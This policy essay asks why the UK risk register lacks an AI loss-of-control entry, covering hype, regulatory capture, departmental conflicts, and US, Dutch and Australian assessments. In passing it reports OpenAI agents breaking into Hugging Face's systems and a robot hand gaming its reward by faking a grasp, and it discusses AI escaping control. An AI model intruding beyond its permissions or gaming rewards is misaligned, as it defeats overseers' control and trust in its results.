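If ministers had been worried about feeding hype, they could easily have said so in the government's response, because a cross-party committee had just made a similar argument. Instead, the response cited a prediction that the British AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035. In her covering letter, Donelan cited praise from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence that the government's approach was working. Officials worried about flattering the industry would probably have left out both the prediction and the praise.

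The Green peer Baroness Bennett said in the January 2026 debate on MI5's warning that there was "a great deal of hype around AGI", or human-level AI, according to Hansard. She said more and more experts doubted that the approach behind large language models could reach AGI without some kind of physical body. She was more concerned that people would treat a computer's judgement as infallible. An emergency planner could agree with her and still want an AI entry in the national risk assessment, since excessive trust in machines is one way people could gradually lose control.

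Bennett is not in the government, and Lord Leong did not address her point about hype when he replied on the government's behalf. The Parallel Parliament transcript shows that he did not mention hype on 3 February either, when peers asked him about superintelligence. Narayan came closest of any minister to the distraction argument. Later that month, he welcomed a move away from "abstract, very long-term questions", but he was describing international discussions about AI, not the contents of the register.

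### "Hoax" and "regulatory capture"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Two days later, Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, ABC News, 2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. Later that day he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

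David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has taken the argument further, saying in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic". Basu writes that Sacks has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that set off the new alarm, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Basu's article contains no evidence that anyone coordinated the warnings.

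At the end of November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

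Trump and Sacks both regard the alarm as manufactured, but they disagree about how regulation would affect the companies asking for it. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thinks the rules would protect the companies. If Trump is right that the rules would ruin them, the companies are arguing against their own interests, which makes their warnings more believable.

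Both men were arguing against regulation, not explaining the contents of a risk register. Sacks does not object to all caution. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval system.

### Do warnings sell AI?

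Companies gain from seeming powerful and from seeming responsible. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

A true warning about an AI model can also advertise what the model can do. On the day Amodei published his plan, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The news was alarming, and it also showed customers how capable the models were. Experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

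The financial evidence on whether warnings about AI risk help the industry is mixed. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its warnings had evidently not deterred investors, though this does not show that they attracted any. But in September, share prices slipped when investors thought companies might build AI more slowly. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Such delays are expensive, which is a reason to doubt that the company's warnings are just advertising.

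A company's warning is not evidence against the danger, even if the company would benefit from giving it. In an invented example, a planner thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. She believes the company would give the warning with 80% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, since the publicity is useful either way. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate only to about 6.6%. If she instead heard it from an independent scientist, who would give it with 50% probability if the danger were real and 10% if it were not, her estimate should rise to about 21%. Neither warning gives her a reason to go below 5%.

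Planners can listen to independent scientists. In the January debate, peers quoted Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton, none of whom runs a company that sells AI models. Academics can gain attention and grants by warning about the danger, but that is a much smaller incentive than a share sale that raises more than $81 billion. Many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey also took the danger seriously. Planners can also listen to MI5, which does not sell AI models.

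A register entry on loss of control would be a poor advertisement for AI companies, because it would describe a company's product failing so badly that nobody could easily stop it. The 2026 entry based on the CrowdStrike outage did not make CrowdStrike look good. A salesperson might still boast that even the British government plans for such powerful AI, but customers can already hear how powerful AI is from the companies' own chief executives.

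### Does the subject crowd out present harms?

Several witnesses told the Lords committee that concern about existential risk was distracting from more limited but immediate dangers, and some said it was distracting from AI's opportunities. Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's first safety policy, which she says concentrated on possible future catastrophes and gave too little attention to problems such as ordinary chatbot errors.

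The worry is reasonable because governments employ few AI specialists, and those who could write a loss-of-control scenario may also work on deepfakes or biased software. The Zurich experiments suggest that the public can worry about both kinds of risk, but they did not measure how officials divide their time.

This argument is stronger against making takeover the centre of AI policy than against listing it in the register. The register includes nuclear miscalculation, and planners are still expected to prepare for floods. The Lords committee itself wanted the government to work on immediate harms and on warning signs of catastrophe at the same time.

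The committee's judgement that it was almost certain nothing existential would happen also covered only the three years to early 2027, while the register looks five years ahead for accidents. Loss of control has since become a present problem as well as a future one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and by November AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Baroness Harding, a former member of the committee, told peers in January 2026 that there were "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control. She may not have changed her mind, since a committee's report need not match each member's view.

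### Would an entry help large companies?

Sacks has a point about fixed costs. Suppose audits and risk assessments cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half of its revenue. The start-up might have to close or sell itself to the larger company, regardless of what either believed about takeover.

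Some people who want regulation have the same concern. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Noah calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Lords committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and repeated the request after Donelan's response, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*.

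A law could protect small developers by exempting them. But VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long warned that people can download smaller models and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. Legislators would have to choose between burdening small companies and exempting some dangerous models.

An entry in the register does not force that choice. It obliges a government department to make sure plans exist, but it does not require a start-up to pay for an audit, nor does it give Anthropic a licence its rivals lack. Lobbyists could later cite the entry to support a licensing law, though they can already cite MI5 and the International AI Safety Report.

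The greater danger is that the companies would influence the entry's content. Officials would need their help to describe how an advanced model might escape and how to contain it. A company that keeps its models private could steer the scenario towards the kind its competitors release, which anyone can download. The government already has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which Leong said would secure access to their models and influence how they develop.

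When the Lords committee asked for stronger protection against capture in 2024, Donelan replied that everyone joining the research unit of the AI Safety Institute had to declare conflicts of interest. Declarations help with individual researchers' conflicts, but not with a department's dependence on companies for information. The independently chaired expert panels that challenge other entries in the national risk assessment would be a better safeguard, if they included people from small companies and universities.

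### Critics of the companies who share the fear

Some of the people most worried about loss of control are also among the AI companies' strongest critics, so officials who list it as a risk would not be taking the industry's side. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center led a public attack on one of those companies.

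*The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called the attempt to build self-improving AI reckless. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

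The signatories' complaint about lobbying is similar to Sacks's, but many of them draw the opposite conclusion about the danger. Two of them, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have warned for years that AI could escape human control.

Signing does not commit anyone to that view, because the text attributes the warning to Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who belongs to the movement to accelerate AI. Some have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded its competitor xAI and now runs another AI company. But the organisation that led the statement believes both that the danger is real and that Anthropic exploits it, and a minister could take the same position when adding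 loss of control to the register.

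## Do departments that promote AI keep the scenario out?

From 2023 until July 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had to both help the AI industry grow and maintain the government's list of AI dangers. This was a conflict of interest, and DSIT's ministers often answered questions about danger by describing opportunities. But nobody has publicly shown that the conflict kept loss of control over AI out of the National Risk Register (NRR), and some of DSIT's own work on the risk is evidence against that inference.

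### How the conflict would work

Rishi Sunak set up DSIT in 2023. According to Penketh of BCS, the professional body for IT, its remit was to drive economic growth and make Britain a science and technology superpower. The department also kept the AI Risk Register and housed the AI Security Institute (AISI).

This was normal under British rules, which require a lead department to identify the serious risks in its field as well as plan for them. In its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) argued that the department with day-to-day responsibility for a subject understands it best and has the best relationships for dealing with it. For AI, those relationships include the companies that the department wants to grow.

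An official in a department that promotes AI could keep loss of control out of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) without suppressing anything. Under the older NSRA method, a department proposed a new risk and a cross-government group then discussed it. If DSIT never proposed loss of control, the group may have had nothing to discuss, and nobody had to write down a reason. The lack of a written record therefore proves little about whether the department kept the scenario out. The official could have ordinary reasons for not proposing it. A proposal takes staff time, investors might ask awkward questions about it, campaigners would use the entry to demand stricter laws, and the official's minister wants to announce new data centres.

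She would also have reasons to propose the risk. A department can use a high score in the register to ask the Treasury for money, and AISI would gain influence from a risk that few people outside it could assess.

Other departments also promote industries whose risks are in the register. The energy department wants more nuclear power stations, yet the register has an entry for a civil nuclear accident. Chernobyl is so well known that the department would look absurd if it left nuclear accidents out. Loss of control of AI has caused no comparable disaster, so it is much easier to omit. If promoting an industry does distort the register, it probably does so most for risks that have never occurred.

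DSIT could also lead on an emergency. In December 2025 the prime minister moved responsibility for severe space weather from the energy department to DSIT (Starmer, 2025). Solar storms are not caused by British companies, and DSIT now had to make sure that the whole of government was ready for them.

The government has a partial safeguard against weak lead departments, but it starts too late to help here. The Covid-19 Inquiry found the lead-department model "not appropriate" for emergencies that affect the whole country, and wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparation for them. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that ministers refused to abolish the model. Instead, they expanded the role of the Cabinet Office, which now co-sponsors planning for such emergencies with the department that owns the risk.

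However, this larger role applies only to risks that have already been assessed for the NSRA and given a catastrophic impact score. If loss of control is not in the NSRA, the extra oversight does not cover it. The Cabinet Office also advises the prime minister on who should lead when an emergency has no obvious owner, as it explains in *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, but that advice comes after the emergency has begun.

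### Opportunities first

The Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) covers long-term dangers, but its chapter on AI mentions "significant economic and societal benefits" before any risk. The opening paragraph says that balancing risks and opportunities is crucial. The chapter cites the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 programme for growth through AI, and predicts "huge gains in productivity".

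This is weak evidence against DSIT, because the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced the CRA. The whole government shared the optimism. Pat McFadden, then the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, was similarly positive about other subjects in his foreword to the CRA, writing that tackling chronic risks could boost the cyber industry and create skilled jobs in preventing fraud.

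DSIT's ministers shared this optimism about AI. In July 2025, when Parliament asked what the department was doing to raise awareness of AI's risks, the minister Feryal Clark began her answer by saying the government was "hugely optimistic" about AI. She then said that advanced AI could lead to serious security risks.

Baroness Lloyd, a minister in both DSIT and the business department, made the fullest case for promoting AI as a way to keep Britain safe on 29 January 2026. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, had asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and Baroness Foster wanted the government to recognise the risk of extinction as a national security priority. According to Hansard (2026), Lloyd ended her reply with the government's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI, and said "This is the way that will keep us safest of all."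 She argued that Britain's resilience depends on being competitive, because it matters who builds the models and the infrastructure. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as a way to dismiss Hunt's proposal.

Lloyd's argument has some merit. AISI had tested more than 30 models, and AI companies may cooperate more readily with a country that matters to their business. But Britain could become a leader in AI and still have no plan for what to do if an American or Chinese system escapes. Growth could even make an escape worse, since the system could do more damage in a country that runs its hospitals and banks with AI agents.

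She did say that AISI prioritised tracking abilities that could help AI evade control, and that the Alignment Project was distributing £15 million for research. She also mentioned more than £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. That is at least 33 times the £15 million, though the comparison leaves out AISI's own budget and the government may get some of its investments back.

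A minister could reject a moratorium for reasons other than growth. In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable, and Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. These objections don't apply to an entry in the risk register, which would not restrict AI development.

Kanishka Narayan, then Minister for AI Opportunities, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights four weeks later. He described the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as "a very insular, elite conversation". He also said people too often assume a trade-off between innovation and safety. If he believed that, he had little reason to see a register entry as a threat to growth.

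Narayan's evidence points to a simpler way for a department to miss a risk, which is to examine harms one at a time. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him whether the government had finished its analysis of gaps in AI regulation. He said he had not seen a single review covering the whole of AI. His department took one kind of harm, such as online abuse of children, and asked whether the law covered it, a method that works best for harms that have already produced victims.

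### A new name for the Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. The dangers listed in the announcement were all forms of misuse (chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse) and did not include loss of control.

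Ministers said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but they did not say this about AI takeover. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". The announcement therefore does not show that ministers dropped AI takeover to please the industry.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) raised the danger that the announcement had left out. In a letter to Onwurah, he cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said the country must not ignore those risks, and argued that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI without reducing its dangers.

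In 2026 Narayan gave two more reasons for the renaming, though he warned that his information was second-hand. He said that AI had growing implications for national security and that the new name probably helped the institute recruit certain kinds of people. The renaming is good evidence that DSIT wanted safety work to sound compatible with growth, but it does little to show that DSIT wanted to hide the risk of losing control of AI.

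### The AI bill that did not arrive

The delayed AI bill is better evidence that commercial and diplomatic worries can hold back a safety measure. In 2024 the new Labour government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that an early plan would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. It says ministers postponed the bill to stay in line with the United States and avoid deterring AI companies from expanding in Britain. They then considered a wider bill that would also cover copyright.

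TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* repeats an allegation, made to The Guardian by anonymous Labour sources, that the government delayed the AI safety bill to please the Trump administration. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes commentators who went further and inferred that Britain wanted to avoid American tariffs, both when it delayed the bill and when it refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit.

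Ministers have given a different reason in public. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, left out the AI bill but included a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let companies test new products under relaxed rules. In a debate on 4 June that Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer pressed the minister to explain the change. The minister replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors best, so most systems should be regulated at the point of use. She did not mention Washington or investors. Earlier in the debate, a Labour peer had been franker about her own party's government, saying that "the UK fears impeding growth".

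Lord Rook had asked Narayan in February about rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its work with other countries on AI safety. Narayan called the United States a key ally and listed the other governments whose ministers he had met, but he did not admit to any pressure.

Even if the anonymous sources are right about the bill, the White House has little reason to object to a register entry. The bill would have placed duties on American companies, while an entry would place them on British officials. A British minister might still object, because publishing an official estimate of the damage from a runaway AI system would be awkward after shelving the law on testing such systems. Nobody has reported that a minister reasoned this way.

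The claim about the register is an inference. Documenting it would require evidence such as emails released under freedom of information law, a former official's account of a rejected proposal, or a Treasury objection to a draft entry. No such evidence has appeared in Parliament's exchanges about the register.

### A former adviser joins Anthropic

In September 2026 Matt Clifford, the architect of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, took a job at Anthropic. He had advised the prime minister on AI until the previous year, and he still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in research. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reports that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America.

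Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the job a "global lobbying role" and said keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before letting him stay at ARIA, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping out of certain decisions.

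Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, saying he did not want his new job to become a distraction, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. On the day he resigned, a second Commons committee, the Business and Trade Committee, asked ministers to publish their assessment of the conflict and say whether they would review the rules on such moves (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

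The episode shows how close the people who design Britain's AI policy are to the companies it affects. It doesn't show that anyone lobbied over the register, and neither committee suggested that anyone did. Clifford took the job after the register's 2026 edition came out. Anthropic, his new employer, also warns about loss of control more prominently than most of its competitors, so it isn't obvious that its lobbyists would want the scenario left out.

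Onwurah's letter began with a different subject, the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. She asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety arrangements, what reporting requirements existed, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. A department responsible for a loss-of-control entry would have to answer much the same questions.

### What DSIT did about the risk

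DSIT funded AISI and research into keeping AI systems under control, and it included loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI Risk Register. A department trying to suppress the subject would have done less. But none of this required anyone to write an emergency plan, so a department could do all of it and still prefer to keep loss of control out of the NRR.

The timing is a bigger problem for the theory, because critics in late 2023 were making the opposite complaint. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a member of a Lords committee told Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, that witnesses thought policy had "pivoted away from innovation" and towards risk. McLean said she could see why, since her part of government had spent much of the summer preparing for the AI safety summit.

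If enthusiasm for growth was the main obstacle, the months after the summit were the best time for officials to propose an entry on loss of control. They had a prime minister who had spoken publicly about losing control of AI, and a new institute to supply the evidence. The next edition, published in January 2025, still had no entry. Labour's plan for AI growth came out the same month, so a late change of mind is possible. But a simpler explanation is that nobody had proposed the risk, or that it had failed one of the tests for new risks.

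DSIT may also have lacked the influence to get a strange new risk onto the list. Dunlop recalls in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government, that the department struggled at first to exert influence across Whitehall.

### The Cabinet Office takes over

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. The table shows where the main work on AI went, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* and Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

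| Function | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models (AISI) | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Use of AI in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Investing in AI companies (Sovereign AI Unit) | DSIT | Business department |
| National Risk Register | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |
| AI Risk Register | DSIT | Not mentioned in the announcement |

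AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, alongside the team that runs the NRR, while the Sovereign AI Unit is in a different department. An AISI scientist who thinks loss of control belongs in the register therefore no longer needs a department responsible for economic growth to propose it. Louise Haigh, who was appointed Minister for the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026), heads the department that contains both AISI and the NRR team.

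But much of the conflict between promoting AI and keeping it safe remains. The Cabinet Office now has to expand the use of AI across the civil service. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government must pursue AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Narayan, who now attends cabinet, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department, as Penketh notes. The same minister is therefore still responsible for both AI safety and the growth of the industry.

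The move could also slow the government's work on AI. Dunlop argues that DSIT could consider AI as a whole, and that splitting its work among three departments will reduce focus and coordination. Tarassenko told peers that a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of advanced models.

The 2026 register can't show whether the change made a difference. The government published it on 14 July, about a week before it announced the new structure, so officials prepared it while DSIT still ran AI policy. The classified NSRA may show an effect sooner because officials update it several times a year, but the public can't read it.

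The next edition of the register will be only a weak test of whether DSIT's growth role kept the scenario out, because so much else changed in the same summer. AI agents broke into a real company's systems, and ministers themselves began to warn of loss of control. Either could produce an entry even if DSIT had never been an obstacle. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that DSIT's growth role was the main obstacle. She puts the chance of an entry at 70% if it was and 50% if it was not. An entry should then raise her estimate from 30% to only about 38%, and the lack of one should lower it to about 20%.

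The government's list of lead departments could provide more evidence. If a new version names a department responsible for loss of control of AI, Parliament could ask that department when it received that responsibility and whether DSIT had ever asked for it.

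## Do governments outside Britain give the same reasons?

American, Dutch and Australian officials, like British ones, say that AI mainly worsens dangers governments already plan for and that nobody knows enough about the more extreme possibilities. Their statements do not include the British argument that AI belongs on a separate list of chronic risks, an argument that seems to depend on how Britain organises its documents.

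These statements describe how each government thinks about AI risk in general. None of them addresses a missing entry, which is what Mohamed asked the Cabinet Office about, so using them to explain what is or isn't on a national list requires some inference.

### The United States: a duty to list unlikely threats

The United States comes closest to having an official assessment that covers AI takeover, because Congress ordered one on global catastrophes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to assess events that could seriously set back human civilisation. The U.S. Code requires their report to include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years and a list of threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". Officials therefore could not leave out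 a threat just because they thought it unlikely.

Congress listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies", but did not mention AI by name. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA made AI the sixth subject of the study they commissioned from RAND.

The Strategic National Risk Assessment is a closer American equivalent of the National Risk Register (NRR) than the study, which covers only global catastrophes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) uses the assessment's economic threshold.

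RAND announced the study in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the department's deadline for reporting to Congress. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) gave AI its own chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They warned that their results did not necessarily reflect the department's opinion, so the study is not a statement of what officials believe, even though officials asked for it.

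They argued that AI, unlike an asteroid or a volcano, has no physical force of its own but makes other risks worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". Somebody can use it to cause a catastrophe, or it can influence important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. As a harmless example of the second problem, they described a robot hand that researchers trained to grab a ball. A human observer rewarded the hand for success, and it learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball.

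The chapter has a short section on takeover because Willis and colleagues thought no report on catastrophic AI risk would be complete without one. They noted that the subject had moved from science fiction into conversations among government leaders. They called the likelihood of takeover over a period such as 100 years "unknowable", and for the next 30 years they found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur". They also said it was unclear what a highly capable AI would do to cause a global catastrophe, and described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

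The 30-year judgement has thin support. Its footnote cites two works, one on AI consciousness and one on whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. An AI system doesn't have to be conscious to escape control, and gradual progress could still produce a dangerous one. The researchers also acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of AI risk in either direction. One would expect a lack of compelling evidence if the danger were small, but also if it were large and few people had studied it.

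They did report some numbers, including a study in which 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. If that risk is spread evenly over the 26 years from 2024, it comes to just under 1% in five years, which would score 2 out of 5 for likelihood in the NRR. RAND's figure for a supereruption, about one every 15,000 years, comes to roughly 0.03% in five years and would score 1. RAND assessed both risks, even though the volcano estimate is based on geological records, while the AI estimate is based on opinions and covers every kind of AI catastrophe.

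The assessment could include "unaligned artificial general intelligence" because it did not need a likelihood score for every threat. One of its charts instead compares risks by how far their consequences would spread and how good the evidence is. Nuclear war was also kept in, even though estimates of its chance this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. British officials could use a similar chart for risks they can't score.

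### What inclusion did not achieve

The assessment included AI, but only for the other five threats did the researchers list ways to improve response and recovery, such as evacuations for asteroids and stockpiles of food for nuclear war. For AI, they wrote that this was "not applicable", because nobody knew how a catastrophe would unfold or what it would lead to.

That goes too far. The same chapter recommends that people keep the ability to modify or roll back AI systems when something goes wrong. Even without knowing exactly how an AI would go wrong, a government could at least work out who would order a rollback, which companies would have to carry it out and how hospitals would manage in the meantime.

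The act partly fills the gap by requiring a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in any catastrophe, including one that disables much of the country's infrastructure for a long time. *Senate Report 117-254*, on the original U.S. bill, describes a national exercise to test the plan. Like the British practice of planning for shared consequences, this approach is weak against an AI system that is still active.

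Other RAND researchers treated emergency response as possible. Nine months after RAND announced the American assessment, the study that the British government commissioned, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), argued that emergency protocols could help to reduce the risks. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) listed loss of human control alongside cyber attacks and biological weapons, and asked 24 American experts which policies would best prevent such catastrophes. By September 2026, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* was introducing a paper on American strategy by saying that "a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible".

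These are different researchers, so RAND has not formally withdrawn its earlier judgement. But AI agents have now broken into a real company's systems, so "thought exercises" describes the subject poorly. The law requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next one is due in December 2033. Until then, American policy depends on politicians who may not share the researchers' caution, such as President Trump, who has called the danger a hoax.

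### The Netherlands: the danger is in the user

The Dutch national assessment is much more like the British one. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research institutes and both Dutch intelligence services, produced the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) for the national security coordinator. Experts scored its more than 60 scenarios on five-point scales for likelihood and impact. The assessment's nine themes include infectious diseases, cyber threats and the failure of vital infrastructure, but not AI.

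The age of the 2022 Dutch analysis may be part of the reason, since its experts met in January and February of that year, before ChatGPT appeared. But the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* confirms that the analysis still underpins national security policy.

In *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (December 2024), the Dutch intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the security coordinator (NCTV) expected AI to strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands, because it helps hackers, spies, terrorists and criminals do more harm with less effort. They said the threat to national security lay in how people used the technology and what they intended, not in the technology itself. They also wrote that extreme depictions of AI did not do justice to the facts, and that AI would certainly not mean the end of humanity.

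The Dutch services dismissed the danger more firmly than any British minister or security chief quoted so far. The head of MI5 later rejected the comparison with films too, but he was warning about systems that escape human control. The Dutch services mentioned such systems only as a hypothetical future, and wrote that most experts doubted AI with the full range of human abilities would ever exist.

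Their own analysis makes "certainly" hard to defend. They wrote that AI could have unintended side effects on national security, which need not involve a malicious user. They also called people's inability to understand how modern language models reach their decisions a large and possibly dangerous shortcoming. Without that understanding, it is hard to be sure that all the danger comes from the user.

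In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. Aerdts (2026) replied in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* that nobody could foresee exactly how AI would change society, so the cabinet was not relying on one specific scenario. It would pursue the opportunities, reduce the risks, follow developments closely and adjust its policy to their effects. She wrote that there was no point at which the law would forbid further development.

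Uncertainty about AI doesn't justify having no emergency scenario for it, though it is a good reason not to base a whole AI policy on one forecast. The Dutch government's analysts prepared more than 60 scenarios without expecting them all to happen, so adding one about AI would not commit the government to a view of the future. Waiting to see what effects emerge is also risky if the first serious effect is a system that people can't shut down.

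Aerdts's main answer to concerns about dangerous AI was the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks with large effects on society. She did not discuss the national risk assessment, and the committee had not asked about it.

Aerdts had relied on the same law that April, when a member of parliament asked whether she shared experts' concerns about increasingly autonomous AI assistants, including the threat to human control (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*). She said she did, but she described a fairly modest loss of control, in which users no longer know what their assistants are doing or where their personal data goes. She added that a model's far-reaching autonomy might create systemic risks, and that people must be able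 to stop AI systems used for high-risk purposes.

Unlike British ministers, Dutch ministers can answer that the AI Act puts legal duties on developers. But those duties are mostly about prevention, so the Dutch government would still need a plan for responding if a model escaped despite its developer's risk assessment.

### Australia: act before the evidence is complete

Two official Australian statements from 2026 differ considerably. The first is a reply to a Senate inquiry on AI that finished in November 2024. AdNews' *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*, an account of the inquiry, quotes a warning that AI could be used to design chemical weapons or could end up "evading human control".

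The Australian Government (2026) published its reply on 1 April. Its first two goals for AI were to capture the opportunity and spread the benefits, and its third was to keep Australians safe. It said existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. According to the reply, the Home Affairs department, which leads on AI and national security, thought AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks" and might create new and unknown ones.

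The Australian Government said it was preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and that its general crisis framework covered how to manage one. It did not describe such an incident or mention loss of control. The blogger simplythought complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government "does not engage with this at all".

Governments can't write a separate plan for everything, so a general framework can be enough if it settles who takes charge and how departments work together. But a sentence about "any potential" incident doesn't show that anyone has tested the framework in an exercise based on a particular AI scenario. Such an exercise would show, for instance, whether anyone in government could reach the right engineers at an American company at three in the morning.

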